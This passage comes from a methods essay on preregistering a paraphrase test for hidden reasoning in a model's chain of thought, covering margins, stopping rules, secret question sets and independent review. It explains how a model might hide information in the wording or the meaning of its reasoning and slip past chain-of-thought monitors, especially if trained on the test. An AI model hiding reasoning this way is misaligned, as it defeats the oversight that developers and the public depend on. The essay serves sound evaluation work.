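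The most worrying entry is a check that Gringras never ran. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the study's main scores, and Gringras planned to compare them with doctors' scores and revise the instructions to Opus if agreement was poor. Only seven replies have scores from both. On a scale where 4 is the worst omission, Opus gave these replies an average of 1.43, while two doctors gave averages of 0.14 and 0.00. The doctors used a different rubric, which may explain much of the gap, but readers can't be sure without the missing check. They know it is missing only because Gringras registered it and reported leaving it out.

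### A registration for the running example

The table gives a complete registration for the paraphrase test. The developer would fill it in after a pilot on separate questions and before running any paraphrases.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Reliance on information hidden in the wording or formatting of the chain of thought. The test doesn't cover codes carried by the meaning, or whether a monitor would notice misbehaviour. |
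| Model version | The exact checkpoint the developer plans to release, with its default settings. Any further training requires a new test. |
| Questions | 1,000 free-answer questions from 1,000 different problems, drawn at random from a sealed pool, with another 1,000 in reserve. |
| Arms (conditions) | Original reasoning, no reasoning and paraphrased reasoning. With original and paraphrased reasoning, the model receives the first part of the text and writes the rest. |
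| Scale | Drop in accuracy, in percentage points. The developer will also publish all three scores, the retained share, and the numbers of answers lost and gained. |
| Margin and reason | 4.6 points, a tenth of the benefit of reasoning that the pilot established. A stricter line at 1 point, because the developer can tolerate 20 hidden successes in 2,000 attempts. |
| Positive control | A copy of the model trained to gain 10 points from coded reasoning must give an alarming result, and a healthy copy a reassuring one. Otherwise the test doesn't count. |
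| Analysis | Paired, with an interval of 2.24 standard errors on each side to allow for two looks at the data. Unusable replies count as wrong, and a second calculation leaves them out. |
| Stopping rule | Analyse the first 1,000 questions. If the interval includes 4.6 points, run the reserve questions, analyse all 2,000 together, and stop. |
| Action if entirely below 1 point | Rely on chain-of-thought monitoring. |
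| Action if entirely below 4.6 points, but not below 1 | Rely on monitoring for now, and read the paraphrases behind all new errors within 30 days. |
| Action if 4.6 points is still inside the interval | Stop relying on monitoring until a larger registered test is done. |
| Action if entirely above 4.6 points | Stop relying on monitoring and treat hidden reasoning as material. |
| Who may change what | The test team may rerun crashed jobs and must log each one. The head of safety and an outside reviewer may together change anything else, but only before anyone sees a paraphrase result. |

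With these entries, the interval in the running example widens to 0–4 points, so the developer could still rely on monitoring while staff investigate the drop.

The registration should also include the program that marks the answers, because changing it can outweigh every other effect. Singh changed only the rule for extracting final answers from a model's replies to a set of maths problems, and the model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same replies.

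Before lodging the registration, the evaluator should try the analysis on invented results to find any instruction that two people could read differently. Singh's own audit had such an instruction. The plan was to judge each claim against a margin of 2 points, and also against the claim's own margin if it had one. None of the sources had set a margin, but Singh at first treated the largest difference each source had reported as its margin. This raised the number of claims based on too few questions from one to five, and the number fell to four when Singh excluded a claim about image captions. The published figure stayed at four for ten days, until Singh withdrew that reading of the plan and the count returned to one. Trying the analysis on an invented claim with no margin would probably have exposed the ambiguity.

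### When the next model has a different baseline

Suppose the developer's next model scores 90% with reasoning and 70% without it on the same kind of questions. The reliance gap is now 20 points, so the old margin of 4.6 points would let a paraphrase remove almost a quarter of the benefit. Applying the original rule to the new scores gives a margin of only 1.7 points. A developer that expects to repeat the test should therefore register the rule for calculating the margin as well as the margin itself.

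The new margin may be too small to test. If the paraphraser still garbles 4% of chains of thought and about 8% of answers still change, the developer would need more than 10,000 questions for a 90% chance of a reassuring result. Choosing harder questions, on which the new model needs its reasoning more, would usually take less work than running that many.

A new model can also change what a measure means. Gringras scored how much more each model withheld from patients than from doctors, and across three versions of GPT the figure went from +0.82 to −0.52 to −1.27. The two newer models often gave doctors blank replies, which the scoring treated as the worst kind of omission, so the figure alone could suggest that OpenAI had cured the problem and then overcorrected. Without the blanks, the middle figure would have been +0.41. The samples were small and the comparison was exploratory, but it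 shows why a registration should set a limit on unusable replies. If a new model exceeds that limit, the evaluator should fix the test before applying the threshold.

### Margins that loosen with each release

A developer could loosen its margin a little for every release and have a decent reason each time. If the margin grew by a quarter at each release, it would triple after five, from 4.6 points to 14. Drug regulators face a similar problem when companies compare each new drug only with the one before it.

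Some changes are justified, for example when a developer replaces the test with a harder one. A simple safeguard is to apply a looser margin only from the following release, so that no model benefits from a change that its own results prompted. The developer should also keep publishing the verdict under the original margin. Readers could then see that the fifth model passed at 14 points and would have failed at 4.6, and judge whether the reasons for the change are sound.

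### Thresholds that become training targets

Once a release depends on a paraphrase drop below 4.6 points, engineers have a reason to train for a small drop. Training a model to cope with paraphrases may discourage it from hiding information in its wording. But the model could learn to carry the same information in the meaning of the text, where paraphrasing wouldn't remove it. The drop would then shrink and become a much weaker measure of hidden reasoning.

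Selection has a similar effect even if nobody trains on the measure. If a developer tests ten checkpoints, each with a true drop exactly equal to the margin, the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 22%.

The developer should run the registered test once, on the checkpoint it has already chosen, with questions and a paraphraser that it didn't use during development. The registration should disclose whether anyone used paraphrase results to train the model or choose the checkpoint. If someone did, the developer needs evidence from a different kind of test, such as a comparison with a trusted model.

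### Keeping the questions secret

A public registration is awkward when the questions have to stay private so that they don't leak into the next model's training data.

The developer can publish the margin, analysis and actions in full, but only a cryptographic hash of the questions. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different string. After the test, an outside reviewer can recalculate the hash to confirm that the developer used the questions it had committed to. Singh recorded a hash for the frozen list of claims.

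But a hash can't show that the developer made only one commitment. It could commit to ten sets of questions and later reveal the set that gave the best result. An outside registry that numbers every entry and shows how many a developer has made would prevent this. It would also settle when each entry was made. Jonnalagadda's evidence that the plan came before the test is a code repository's change history, where people can set the dates themselves. Gringras used OSF, a public registry for research plans, whose dates are harder to dispute.

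Secrecy can also hide a bad test, because the public can't tell from a hash whether the questions are too easy or the paraphraser changes the wording too little. At least one person outside the company should therefore read the questions and a sample of the paraphrases before the test, and say publicly whether they are suitable.

### Who sets the margin

According to Fleming and colleagues, drug companies often knowingly choose margins that are too wide. A developer that sets its own margin has the same conflict of interest.

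The developer knows things that outsiders don't, such as how often the model will face a given task and how many failures human reviewers would catch. An outsider without this information, who loses nothing if a good model is delayed, could easily demand a margin that no test can meet. So it makes sense for the developer to propose the margin and for someone independent to approve it. METR already reads unredacted versions of Anthropic's reports after testing, and could also approve the margin beforehand.

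If the two sides disagree, each should give its reasons in the same terms, such as the number of hidden successes it would tolerate in 2,000 attempts. The developer should use the stricter margin unless the reviewer changes its mind before the test. For the most serious harms, a government should probably choose the tolerable number, since this is a decision about how much risk to impose on the public. Governments haven't done this for hidden reasoning, and a developer preparing a release can't wait for them.

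A developer may also decline to set a margin. Readers will then set their own, as Singh did with 2 points, and the developer will have little basis for objecting to their choice.

### Changing the plan

Keeping to a registered plan produces a worse answer when the plan turns out to be wrong. Tests of hidden reasoning are new, so evaluators will often discover faults that nobody anticipated. Singh, for example, found after seeing the results that a software fault had left many comparisons out of the analysis, and not at random. Fixing it was clearly right, even though the results were already known, and increased the number of usable comparisons by 44%.

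An evaluator can change the registration by adding a dated amendment and leaving the original text as it was. The amendment describes the change, the reason for it, and whether anyone had seen results by then. Singh's registrations have a section for these amendments, so readers can follow the count of flagged claims from one to five and back to one.

An amendment made before anyone has seen the data barely weakens the registration, and evaluators should make as many as they need. Suppose the evaluator notices during the pilot that the paraphraser keeps turning fractions into rounded decimals. They can replace it, record the change and run the registered test as planned. The new paraphraser can't have been chosen to suit the paraphrase results, because there aren't any yet.

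If the evaluator notices the rounding only after the test, they should publish the registered result first. They can then report a corrected analysis alongside it, labelled as a later change, and repeat the test with the new paraphraser on new questions. Since another 1,000 questions are easy to run, a developer that keeps the corrected result without repeating the test should have to explain why.
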